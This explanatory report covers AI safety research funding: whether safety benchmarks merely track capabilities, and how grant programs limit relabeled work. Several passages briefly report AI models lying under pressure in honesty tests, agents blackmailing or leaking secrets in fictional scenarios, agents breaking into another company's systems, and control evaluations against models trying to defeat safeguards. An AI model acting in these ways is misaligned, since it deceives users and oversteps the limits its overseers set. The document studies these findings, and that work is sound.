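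They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including mathematics problems, medical exam questions and tests of common sense. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were more spread out.

Principal component analysis then reduced each model's 12 scores to one by finding the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. Models that are good at mathematics tend to be good at medicine and logic too, so this combination arranges them roughly from weak to strong. A model's position on this scale is its capabilities score. The combination captured about 71% of the variation in the chat models' scores.

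Finally, they used the Spearman correlation, ρ, to compare the models' ranking by capabilities score with their ranking on each safety benchmark, after adjusting the benchmarks so that a higher score always meant safer. ρ is 1 if the two rankings match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Here is an example with five invented models, two capability benchmarks and two safety benchmarks:

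| Model | Mathematics | General knowledge | Capabilities score | Quiz on common myths | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | −2.0 | 35 | 70 |
| B | 40 | 70 | 0.0 | 45 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 50 | −0.5 | 50 | 60 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 0.5 | 65 | 55 |
| E | 70 | 80 | 2.0 | 80 | 75 |

With only two capability benchmarks, which here rise together, principal component analysis gives them equal weight. Model A is 20 points below average on both, or 1.41 standard deviations, so its capabilities score is (−1.41 − 1.41)/√2 = −2.0. The correlation is

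ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. On the quiz, only B and C change places, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. On the jailbreak test, Σd² is 18 and ρ is 0.1. A company could expect a more capable model to do better on the quiz, but it would probably have to do something else to resist jailbreaks.

As an example of a high correlation, Ren and colleagues noted that scores on two American college entrance exams in mathematics, the SAT and the ACT, correlate at about 0.82. The correlations between their capability benchmarks averaged 0.68. They treated anything below 0.40 as low, which is sensible for 26 models because the correlation between two unrelated rankings of 26 items will fairly often be 0.2 or 0.3 above or below zero by chance.

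### What the test found in 2024

About half of the safety benchmarks tracked capabilities closely. These are the main results for chat models:

| Area | What the benchmarks reward | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Answers that people prefer | 0.62 and 0.79 |
| Moral knowledge | Recognizing everyday moral judgments | 0.82 |
| Truthfulness | Not repeating common misconceptions | 0.81 |
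| Scalable oversight | Correct answers to very hard or long questions | 0.78 and 0.89 |
| Static adversarial robustness | Coping with a fixed set of tricky inputs | 0.46 to 0.82 |
| Bias | Not relying on stereotypes | −0.37 to 0.33 |
| Calibration | Confidence that matches accuracy | 0.20 |
| Jailbreak resistance | Refusing harmful requests under attack | −0.43 to −0.28 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
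| Weaponization risk | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.88 to −0.81 |

The results for the amount of computing power used in training were similar. More capable models did worse on sycophancy and weaponization risk. The weaponization result is almost true by definition, since more general knowledge of biology usually includes more of the dangerous parts.

A small difference in metric can change the answer completely. The 0.20 for calibration comes from a measure of the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Another common measure, the Brier score, correlated with accuracy at 0.96 because it also rewards correct answers. The Brier score works well for comparing two ways of calibrating the same model, but across different models it mostly reflects differences in accuracy.

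Bias benchmarks can also mislead. One of them, BBQ, has a set of ambiguous questions, where the right answer is that nobody can tell, and a second set where the text gives the answer. Scores on the ambiguous set had a correlation of −0.37 with models' general capabilities, compared with 0.77 for the second set. BBQ's makers included the second set as a comparison, but Ren and colleagues report that developers such as Google DeepMind have presented scores on it as evidence of safety.

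Several of these researchers had also built safety benchmarks, so they had an interest in the outcome. They helped create HarmBench, which supplied the requests for the jailbreak tests and did well. But Dan Hendrycks, the paper's senior author, also helped create the benchmark of moral knowledge, which did badly.

### Results with newer models

The 2024 test covered models such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, which are now several generations old. Later studies mostly support its central finding, but they also give reason to doubt that "safety" is a single property that researchers can compare with capability.

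Truthfulness is the best example, because researchers have since divided it into accuracy and honesty. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) put models in situations that reward lying about a fact, such as writing a press statement for a client who would prefer a different figure. They then asked about the same fact neutrally, several times, to find what each model consistently gave as true. A model counted as lying if its statement under pressure contradicted its neutral answers. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training correlated with accuracy at 0.87 and with honesty at −0.60. None of the leading models they charted was clearly honest in more than 46% of cases.

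Two later evaluations also found that more accurate models aren't always more honest. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that larger open models tended to be more accurate but not consistently more honest. With extended reasoning on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 86% on accuracy and 69% on honesty. Its honesty score was 74% with extended reasoning off. In *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), which evaluated models for use by the Dutch government, GPT-5 was the best model on factual accuracy and the worst on honesty. A company that reports a rising "truthfulness" score may therefore be reporting gains in accuracy, which tends to improve anyway as models get larger.

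The broadest follow-up, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight benchmarks that gave unreliable rankings or barely separated the models. Scores on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capabilities than with scores on other benchmarks with the same label. For privacy and unsafe behavior, the correlation with capabilities was strongly negative, so more capable models did worse. The results held for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

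Desai and colleagues also found that accuracy on BBQ tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. A model that answers "John" may be prejudiced, or it may have missed that the text doesn't give the answer. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model.

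*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) looked for an overall safety score in eight benchmarks and did not find one. Across answers from up to 192 models, a single factor explained only 47% of the differences in results. Three factors explained 77%: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles requests whose harm depends on context. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a change that raises one safety score can lower another.

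The evidence is weakest for agents, models that carry out tasks with tools. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that among 21 models from 2024 and 2025, those with more general knowledge were more likely to blackmail someone or leak secrets in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safe behavior). When they expanded the group to 40 models, the correlation shrank to −0.16, and they could not tell from the data whether the change was real. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists several benchmarks whose makers found that more capable agents were easier to attack or misbehaved more, but it did not independently check those findings. These studies do not support the idea that agents become safer as they become more capable, and they only tentatively support the opposite.

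### What a correlation leaves open

Ren and colleagues infer from a high correlation with capabilities that a problem will probably shrink as models improve, and that safety researchers would therefore do better to work on something else. The problem can still be important. Suppose better models reduce the share of medical answers containing dangerous mistakes from 5% to 1%. The correlation could be close to perfect, but a 1% rate might still be far too high for a hospital using the model today. Research that lowered the rate two years sooner would prevent harm.

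A high correlation between capability and safety scores may also have another cause. The companies with the most capable models tend to have the most money, and they may spend some of it on safety training. Their models would then score well on both kinds of benchmark even if capability itself did not improve safety.

The correlation describes a benchmark across many models, so it can't show whether a particular technique works. In the invented example, suppose a researcher modifies model C so that its quiz score rises from 50 to 62 while its capability scores stay the same. The quiz still correlates highly with capabilities, but the researcher has improved the model beyond what its capabilities would predict. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) recommended this kind of comparison, with researchers measuring both safety and capabilities with and without their method.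 Ren and colleagues reply that such norms are weak because once a benchmark becomes popular, people compare different models on it, and the easiest way to win is to use a bigger model.

A benchmark can also represent its field poorly. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was meant to support experiments on scalable oversight, in which people try to get correct answers out of a model that knows more than they do. The 0.78 in the table is for the models' own accuracy on those questions, so it isn't evidence about whether supervision methods work. It would be a fair criticism of a paper that reported higher accuracy as progress on oversight.

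Low correlations are even harder to interpret, since a benchmark scored by coin toss would also have a low correlation. Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. Wang and colleagues tested 21 models on R-Judge, which asks models to decide whether records of an agent's actions are safe or unsafe. They found that a program that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.69 on the main metric, higher than five of the models, even though all five could tell some safe records from unsafe ones.

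Even a sound benchmark may be a poor measure of harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% tested only for risks already known and defined in advance. They also point out that refusal rates don't account for how often people make each kind of request. Claude 3 Haiku refused about 98% of requests related to self-harm and 81% of those related to violence or extremism. Multiplying the share it did not refuse by how common such requests were in a large collection of real conversations gives about 11 per million for self-harm and 1,500 per million for violence or extremism. The second figure is about 140 times the first, a much larger difference than the refusal rates suggest, and neither figure accounts for how bad the outcomes would be.

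Much safety research can't be tested this way because it has no benchmark. Ren and colleagues left out interpretability, the detection of unusual inputs and the search for planted behavior because they had no well-established benchmarks. In Silva's count of conference papers, 761 of the 2,182 on safety were about interpretability. The test also can't assess a mathematical theory of goal-seeking systems or a proposal for regulating AI companies.

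Researchers who know about the test can also learn to pass it. They might choose a metric that happens to have a low correlation, as with the two measures of calibration, or models that give the result they want. Wang and colleagues at first saw an apparent trade-off between two agent-safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and found that whether an AI model graded the answers was a better predictor than subject of which benchmarks agreed. Someone could therefore also make a capability test look distinctive by changing how it is graded.

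### Other ways to judge relevance

Another test is whether a company would do the work for commercial reasons alone. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that safety research should improve safety beyond what would have happened by default. A company that sells a chatbot to law firms already has good reason to stop it from inventing court cases. It has less reason to find out whether the model hides its goals, as long as customers are happy.

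Asking whether a company would do the work anyway helps funders find where money is scarce, but it is a poor way to define safety research because commercial incentives change. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, AI companies had a stronger business reason to contain their agents, and research on containment was no less relevant to safety than before. A company may also do some of the work but not enough, because other people would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. And outsiders seldom know what a company was planning to do.

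Another test is to have researchers name a threat and explain how their work would reduce it. Hendrycks and Mazeika designed a questionnaire, the X-Risk Sheet, for risks that could permanently damage humanity's future. Researchers use it to state which hazards their work addresses, in what future situation it could prevent a large loss of life, and how it might speed up capabilities instead. Hendrycks and Mazeika completed sheets for existing papers as examples. In the sheet for a set of text games that test whether agents behave morally, they acknowledged that the researchers had also made a widely used software library faster, which helps capabilities research a little.

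When Hendrycks recommended the sheets in reply to Scholl's post, another reader predicted that they would become a box-ticking exercise. This reader had spent about two years on AI forecasting and come to think the work didn't matter much for alignment. Yet someone filling in a sheet could easily have connected that work to catastrophic risk, as they could with most AI papers. A colleague of Hendrycks answered that a written explanation at least gives critics something specific to attack, whereas in conversation a researcher can adjust the story to each listener.

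Both are probably right. A sheet gives a careful reader more to assess, but it does little if nobody challenges the answers. Asking for too direct a route is also a risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika stress that accidents in complex systems have many indirect causes, such as a company's attitude to safety or the cost of installing safeguards. A project that makes safeguards cheaper may prevent many accidents without anyone being able to say which ones.

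Expert judgment can cover theory and policy, which the correlation test cannot. Before relying on it, a funder should find out whether experts agree when they classify the same projects separately. Suppose two experts each call 80 of 100 projects relevant to safety. They agree that 70 are relevant and 10 are not, so they agree on 80% of projects. But two people who each said "relevant" 80% of the time at random would agree on 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

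κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

That is well short of the 1 for perfect agreement, and a funder who used only one of these experts would get noticeably different results depending on which it picked. High agreement would not prove the experts right, because experts who trained together may share the same mistake. It helps to include a few who doubt the field's usual assumptions, and to have all the experts write down their reasons before they compare answers.

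### Safety work that also improves capabilities

Many researchers object to counting a gain in capabilities against a safety project. Engineers often make a system safer by making it better at its job. An AI agent that plans further ahead may avoid irreversible mistakes, and a model that understands instructions well is less likely to do something its user didn't want. Hendrycks and Mazeika accept such examples, but they worry that the same improvements make a model more useful to someone who wants to cause harm, so the overall effect on risk is unclear.

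Some researchers argue that they need to advance capabilities to study the problems of more powerful systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that plenty of companies will build those systems anyway, and safety researchers can study them afterwards. This is a good argument against using safety money to fund general advances in capabilities. It is less persuasive against a project whose main result is about safety and that advances capabilities only as a side effect.

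Safety research can also advance capabilities, but the total effect may be small. Suppose the world spends 30 times as much on capabilities as on safety, and each dollar of safety research advances capabilities as much as 20 cents of ordinary capabilities research. All safety research together would then add less than 1% to capabilities effort (0.2/30 ≈ 0.7%). This average can mislead, because one important idea may do more for capabilities than thousands of ordinary projects. A funder therefore has more reason to worry about an unusually powerful new training method than about a slightly more accurate monitor.

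Avoiding every gain in capabilities also has drawbacks. Adversarial training trains image classifiers on deliberately misleading pictures so that they are harder to fool. It does well by the standard of improving safety without improving capabilities, because it makes classifiers less accurate on ordinary pictures and considerably more expensive to train. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge that, for these reasons, most image classifiers in use are trained without it.

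## How a funding program can limit relabeling

A funder that has decided what counts as core work still has to identify it among the applications. A funding boom makes this harder, even if reviewers remain as careful as before.

Suppose that a share p of applications propose core work and the rest propose relabeled work that doesn't serve the funder's goal. If reviewers fund a share s of the core proposals and a share f of the relabeled ones, the core share of awards is

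ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

As an invented example, suppose reviewers fund 50% of core proposals (s) and 10% of relabeled ones (f). If 60% of applications are core, 88% of awards go to core projects. If the boom then brings in enough relabeled proposals to reduce the core share of applications to 20%, the core share of awards falls to 56%, even though reviewers still fund the same percentage of each kind. Out of 1,000 applications, they now fund 100 core projects and 80 relabeled ones.

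To bring the core share of awards back to 88%, reviewers would have to cut f, the share of relabeled proposals they pass, from 10% to about 1.7%, or one in 60. The ratio of core to relabeled awards equals the ratio among applications multiplied by s/f, where s is the share of core proposals they pass. The boom has cut the ratio among applications from 1.5 to 0.25, so s/f has to rise sixfold, from 5 to 30. Reviewers that strict would probably reject more core proposals too. If s fell from 50% to 25% with f at 1.7%, the core share of awards would be 79%, and the program would fund only 50 core projects per 1,000 applications.

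The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had to be very selective in its Alignment Project, a fund for research on keeping advanced AI under human control. It received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Nobody has published the core share of those applications. If 20% of the applications and 88% of the awards were core, then reviewers funded about 53 of 160 core proposals and only 7 of the other 640.

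A funder can also raise p by discouraging people with relabeled work from applying, mostly through how it words the call.

### The call

A loosely worded call for proposals lets applicants decide for themselves what is relevant. The easiest remedy is to list what the program won't fund, because reviewers spend no time on proposals that the list deters people from submitting.

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a $20 million call supported by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Good Ventures, excluded four kinds of proposal. It ruled out work that applies existing machine learning methods without considering safety features such as robustness, studies learning systems without also studying their safety, or defends systems against attackers. It also excluded research that makes a system safer mainly as "a downstream effect" of better performance on ordinary measures such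 as accuracy. This last rule has much the same purpose as the capabilities-correlation test, but reviewers can apply it before anyone has results.

NSF also required a rationale, a safety plan, a validation plan and a section on the system's components, and it returned any proposal that was missing one. Applicants had to explain in plain language what safety meant for their system, under what conditions it would hold and how they would test it. For the larger grants, they had to plan experiments on a real system, and designing a credible experiment takes much more work than adding a heading.

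Applicants could easily borrow much of the remaining language. NSF hoped for "sound design principles which practitioners can leverage to achieve safety specifications". An NSF award abstract on CPS-VO, a website for researchers who study computer-controlled physical systems, contains nearly the same phrase, "sound design principles that practitioners could leverage to achieve safety specifications". The project may be exactly what NSF wanted, but a program officer learns little about it from a sentence that repeats the agency's own wording.

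The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* has the plainest rule against relabeling. It lists ten exclusions for a funding call about the risks of many AI agents interacting. If a project mainly produces a system that performs better, and its safety analysis is "secondary or post hoc", the foundation won't fund it "regardless of framing". The foundation also rejects proposals that apply standard tools, such as reputation systems, without addressing what is different about AI agents, for instance that anyone can copy them. A reviewer still has to judge which part of a project is the main one. The foundation had already made its descriptions of research areas more specific in *Research Grants 2025*, perhaps because looser ones had attracted proposals it didn't want.

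Open Philanthropy instead described at length what it did want. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) listed 21 research areas in technical AI safety, marking eight as favorites and three as areas where it would set a high bar. Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million on this work in five months. It also described its worries that companies will lose control of AI agents about as capable as people, and that today's safety methods will fail on AI far beyond that level. It warned applicants that it might ask them to connect their proposals to these worries.

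A companion guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), went further and set conditions on the experiments. Researchers looking for inputs that make a model misbehave had to find cases where it competently pursues a forbidden goal. Ordinary mistakes didn't qualify, because the funder expected them to become rarer as models improved. For a "control evaluation", which tests whether safeguards hold against a model that is trying to defeat them, applicants needed realistic and valuable tasks, one team to build the safeguards and another to attack them. Someone who studies ordinary chatbot errors can't meet these conditions by changing a title, because they would have to redirect their work to new experiments.

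UK AISI set much looser limits. Under its *Our priority research areas*, a project had to help prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions, or help design systems that don't attempt them. The institute wrote separate questions for different disciplines and invited proposals from anyone who saw "connections between your research and these challenges". It wanted to bring new expertise into the field, but scientists could also respond by relabeling existing work. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) said that computer security and data privacy were in scope if linked to AI safety and security risks, so applicants in those fields had to supply the link.

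Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) specified the product it wanted from its £59 million Safeguarded AI program, which set out to describe AI systems and their surroundings precisely enough for a computer to check a proof that the systems are safe. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the theory teams must define mathematical languages for these descriptions, and the intended output is a single document about as long as a dissertation. A mathematician can contribute existing theory, but it has to fit with everyone else's. Relabeling matters less in this program because existing theory that meets this requirement is still core work.

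A program's goal can also change after the first awards. In its first call, reproduced in Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA promised "quantitative safety guarantees for AI". ARIA now describes the aim as using fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical systems, and its open funding is for cybersecurity. The two aims overlap, but a project could fit one well and the other poorly. Anyone who later evaluates the awards should judge them against the goal ARIA stated when it made them.

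Two calls from 2026 differ more in how specifically they say what they will fund. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer. It lists five groups of projects the foundation wants and has a section on what it won't fund. *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training models. Its list of suggested topics is "non-exhaustive on purpose". The risk of relabeling is limited because the grants are small and a laboratory can't pay students with credits.

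| Program | Main limit on proposals | Existing work that could still qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Four exclusions, plus safety and validation plans | Robotics research that already dealt with safety |
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | 21 described areas, some with required experiments | Work outside the list, which had lower priority but was allowed |
| Alignment Project | Two broad questions | Work in any discipline with a plausible link |
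| Safeguarded AI (theory) | Contribution to shared mathematical languages | Any existing theory that fits them |
| Middle powers call | A specific role for certain countries, and a list of exclusions | Foreign policy research with AI added |
| Tinker credits | Safety research on open models | Most experiments on how training changes a model |

There is little evidence on how well exclusions work, because funders rarely publish the proposals they turned down, and nobody can count the people who read a list of exclusions and didn't apply. The nanotechnology audits suggest that even a fairly strict definition does little to limit relabeling if nobody enforces it.

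### Review

Relabeled work gets through review when the reviewers belong to the applicant's own field or have little time. For Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, NSF said it would usually consult three to ten experts in the fields "represented by the proposal". A proposal on robot control would therefore go to robot control experts, who can tell whether the mathematics is sound but may have no opinion on whether a safety program should fund it. Open Philanthropy had a much clearer idea of what it wanted from AI safety research, but it could only observe the reviews.

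UK AISI had its own experts judge the first, short applications. It scored relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team, and an application had to pass on all five, so high scores elsewhere couldn't make up for low relevance. If reviewers instead averaged scores out of 10, a proposal with a 2 for relevance and 10 for everything else would average 8.4 and beat a proposal with 8 for everything. If every score had to be at least 5, the first proposal would fail.

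Each shortlisted applicant then spent three or four weeks improving the proposal with a "research sponsor" from the institute, who stayed off the final panel to avoid "advocacy bias". A month with an alignment researcher is a good way for a newcomer to turn a project loosely connected to alignment into one that addresses it. But it also teaches someone with a relabeled project how to describe it. Because the sponsor has helped write the explanation of how the work reduces a danger, the panel can learn less from it about what the applicant understands or intends.

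Quick reviews based on short applications make relabeling easier because applicants have less to write. Open Philanthropy asked for 300 words at first. In *Safety Research Grants*, Thinking Machines Lab asks for a one-page summary and promises to review proposals within a week of the deadline. But short forms save honest applicants a lot of wasted effort, and a funder can ask for more from the few it likes. NSF limited the number of proposals by letting each researcher take part in only one per deadline.

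Skilled reviewers have to be paid, and Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* describes a platform that finds evaluators for donors and pays them 2% of the money donors allocate to them, or $200,000 on $10 million of grants. Its founders write that few signs of a good grant are "difficult to game". They also complain that applicants have to reframe the same project for every funder, which wastes honest people's time and gives them practice at relabeling. Donors can read the evaluators' past arguments to decide whom to trust. But evaluators earn more by attracting donors' money, whether or not the work they recommend turns out to be core.

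Another remedy is to ask applicants what they would do without the grant. The closest example among recent calls is *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, which closed in October 2026 and was run by the Foresight Institute, the organization that Drexler and Peterson founded. The institute said it didn't want AI added to "an existing research program" and preferred projects that would have been too slow, expensive or difficult without AI. But a laboratory could truthfully say that AI makes a project possible even if it would have done that project anyway with someone else's money.

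Applicants who are asked what they would do without the grant have an obvious reason to say that it will change everything. Some might invent an answer, as suggested by the academics who called their impact statements "made up stories". A program could also ask for a copy of the laboratory's last funded proposal, with the new experiments marked, which would be harder to embellish. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, UK AISI already asks for the five most relevant earlier outputs from the applicant and collaborators. Reviewers could use these to see how much of the proposal is new, but the institute also judges teams on their expertise and track record, so the same outputs can help someone who proposes more of the same. Asking what applicants would do without the grant is only a proposal so far, and nobody seems to have tested whether it leads reviewers to better choices.

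### The award

Lists of winners show what a call attracted, but they usually give little evidence of how far the winners are continuing old work. NSF announced 11 awards worth $10.9 million from the first round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. At least four are about robots, self-driving cars or other autonomous machines, and only Harvard's summary mentions ChatGPT. All 11 look like core work under NSF's goal, which covered autonomous systems and rare failures. Someone who wanted research on AI that deceives its makers would count far fewer as core. Neither count shows what the researchers would have worked on without the grants.

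UK AISI described three of its 60 awards in some detail, and they differ in how much they build on earlier work. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is developing Scientist AI, a system meant to be safe by design, so its grant supports work that was already about safety. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying theories of incentives and information to a new subject, including what happens when designers can make an AI system forget.

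The third award, to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, is harder to classify. They will test an optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model during training) that Silverstein had already developed with G. Bruno De Luca. Its behavior follows a known probability distribution, so it might make the results of training easier to predict and steer. Testing whether it can steer models away from misaligned behavior puts an existing tool to a new use, which is closer to redirecting than to relabeling. But the project will also test whether a change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance. Under the Cooperative AI Foundation's rule, reviewers would have to decide whether the main contribution was the safety test or the design change.

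Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* mentions two more projects. Benjamin Van Roy will build a mathematical model of how training could produce a catastrophically misaligned system, which is hard to imagine anyone doing without a concern about catastrophe. The statistician John Duchi leads a project on what data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences, a question that might interest a statistician in any decade.

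ARIA's list has titles such as "Monoidal Coalgebraic Metrics" and "Double Categorical Systems Theory for Safeguarded AI". A reader can't tell from the words "for Safeguarded AI" whether the theory is new. No one appears to have compared any of these programs' awards with the winners' earlier papers. Two knowledgeable readers could probably do this for 60 projects in a few weeks.

After choosing which projects to fund, a funder can still influence the work by paying in stages. UK AISI normally pays monthly, after the work is done, based on reports about agreed milestones. If a team can't complete its project and has no valid reason, the funders may stop paying or ask for part of the money back.

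A funder can make relabeling less profitable by paying grants in stages. In the earlier model, with a $500,000 grant, relabeling was worth an average of $95,000 to the chemist and redirecting was worth $80,000. Suppose the funder pays half at the start and half when the laboratory reaches a milestone that the old experiments wouldn't produce, such as testing its first magnetic wires. If a relabeled project has a 30% chance of getting the second payment and a redirected one has a 90% chance, relabeling is worth $60,000 and redirecting $73,000. The chemist now does better by changing the work, even though reviewers are no better at telling the two proposals apart.

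Honest research often fails, so a milestone should test whether the laboratory did the new work rather than whether the work succeeded. If the redirected project's chance of receiving the second payment drops below about 71%, relabeling pays better again. A vague milestone, such as a progress report or a published paper, does nothing to prevent relabeling.

Paying afterwards also favors universities that can cover salaries in the meantime over small nonprofits that can't. UK AISI may make one advance payment, but only in exceptional cases. The method has a sound rationale, but no one has published a comparison of safety grants with and without it.

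### The count

After awarding grants, the agency has to report how much money went to the theme. If the people who made the grants also classify them, each office can use its own definition, as the agencies did with nanotechnology risk research. NIH has gone furthest in taking classification away from individual offices.

NIH's institutes used to count their spending on each disease in different ways. In 2006 Congress told the agency to use one electronic system, which NIH calls Research, Condition, and Disease Categorization. Specialists define each category as a list of terms weighted by importance. Software scores each project's description by the terms it contains, and projects that score high enough go into the category. A project's full cost can count toward several categories, so the category totals add up to more than NIH's budget.

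Suppose a funder builds a similar category for AI safety, where the words "deception" and "oversight" are worth 3 points each, "robustness" is worth 1, and a project needs 4 points to qualify. A project on making image classifiers robust to blurred pictures scores 1, so it doesn't qualify. If its leader adds a sentence saying that robust classifiers may one day help with the oversight of AI systems, the project scores 4 and qualifies.

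The advantage of this method is that the software treats the same text the same way, whichever institute paid for the project. Xie and colleagues' study of minority health grants confirms this, but it also shows that the results depend heavily on wording.

A funder can correct for the software's mistakes if experts check a sample by hand. Let s now be the share of core projects that the software counts, and f the share of other projects that it counts by mistake. Then

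true core share = (counted share − f) / (s − f)

In a hypothetical portfolio of 1,000 projects, 300 are core. If the software labels 90% of core projects (s) and 20% of the others (f) as core, it counts 270 core projects and 140 others, or 41% of the total. The correction gives (0.41 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20) = 30%, the true share.

The correction fails if applicants learn which words the software looks for. Suppose f doubles to 40% as they rewrite their summaries, while the research stays the same. The software now counts 55% of projects, so a funder who still uses the old error rates will calculate a core share of 50%, and the program will appear to have improved greatly. The experts therefore need to check a new sample every year, and they should read publications and research plans as well as the summary.

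Language models, which Silva used to sort conference papers, can classify text by its meaning instead of by matching terms, so some crude additions wouldn't affect the result. But different models sometimes classify the same text differently, and they could also misclassify a thoroughly rewritten proposal.

Checking a sample by hand is fairly cheap. If experts read 100 awards chosen at random from a large program and judge 60 to be core, the true share is probably between 50% and 70%. If two readers each spend three hours on each sampled award, the check takes 600 hours. At $100 an hour, it costs $60,000, or 0.06% of a $100 million program's budget.

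Auditing has the best record of these remedies, at least for finding the problem, because the nanotechnology auditors identified misclassified work by reading project descriptions. But finding misclassified work doesn't correct it, and the share of work with a doubtful label was no lower at the second audit.

### The renewal

At renewal, the funder can compare what a laboratory promised with what it did. If the funder judges only productivity, a relabeled project can do very well, because people publish faster on subjects they already know.

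A second screening helps even if it is far from perfect. In the example where 56% of awards were core, suppose the funder renews 80% of the core projects and 20% of the relabeled ones. The core share of the renewed grants is then 83%, close to what a single, extremely strict review would have achieved. This works only if the second reviewers look at different evidence, because the same kind of summary that misled the first reviewers may mislead them too. By the time of the second screening, the funder has also paid for the relabeled projects once.

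The best-known attempt to limit relabeling is NIH's 2015 check of its AIDS grants, but its effect is hard to separate from that of ending AIDS research's guaranteed share of the NIH budget.

A renewal check also requires a program that lasts. UK AISI reviews a final report from every project to see whether the team delivered what it agreed to. When it announced its first 60 awards, it expected to open another round in the summer of 2026. It has since said in *The Alignment Project* that it is unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. A team that redirected its work for the first round may now have to describe that work in another funder's terms to keep going, or return to its old subject, as the British scientists in Madsen and Nielsen's study tended to do. A funder that wants researchers to make a lasting change of direction probably has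 to offer them some prospect of a second grant.

### The costs of strict definitions

A strict definition may exclude research that turns out to be important. In 2023, NSF excluded work on defending AI systems against attackers from its program. Two years later, Open Philanthropy, which had helped pay for that program, made adversarial machine learning a main part of its own call and counted four of the five topics in that area among its favorites. NSF may have had a good reason for the exclusion, since it funds computer security elsewhere. But a researcher who wanted to start on these problems in 2023 would have had to look for another program.

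Definitions also reflect what a funder already believes. Open Philanthropy said its list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". It set a high bar for conceptual research on the risks and for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, even though it doubted that any existing technique would work on such systems. The Cooperative AI Foundation excludes purely philosophical work. It also excludes simple game theory models unless the applicant has a credible way to extend the results to realistic AI agents. These are sensible ways to avoid vague proposals, but they can also keep out new ideas, many of which start out vague or in a toy model.

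The core share of awards can hide this loss. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applications are core, and 40 of those 200 take an approach that reviewers don't recognize. If reviewers fund 60% of the 160 familiar core proposals and 10% of the 40 unfamiliar ones, they make 96 familiar awards and 4 unfamiliar ones. That is still 50% of the core applications, as in the first example. If reviewers also hold f to 1.7%, 88% of all awards are core, which looks excellent. But unfamiliar approaches made up 20% of the core applications and received only 4% of the core awards.

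UK AISI welcomed people who were just beginning to explore alignment, but it wouldn't pay for training because it expected teams to have the necessary skills already. The projects it funded directly were meant to last only four to six months. It takes a lot of money to get scientists to make even a modest change of subject, and a short grant that excludes training leaves newcomers to cover much of that cost themselves. It is easiest for them to propose work that uses the skills they already have, and relabeling starts with proposals like these.

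A funder can avoid most relabeled applications by not holding an open call. In its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, Coefficient Giving said it was moving staff time from the call to finding gaps in the field. Experts who look for missing projects don't have to reject hundreds of unsuitable applications. But they are more likely to think of people they have met, and people outside their circle have no open call to apply to.

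Applicants can also learn from detailed rules how to get around them. An applicant who reads that safety must not be "secondary or post hoc" will mention safety in the first paragraph of the proposal. Rules about wording are becoming less effective because a language model can now rewrite an old proposal to match a new call in minutes. Rules about experiments should stay effective for longer, because someone still has to do the experiments, but they exclude the most applicants.

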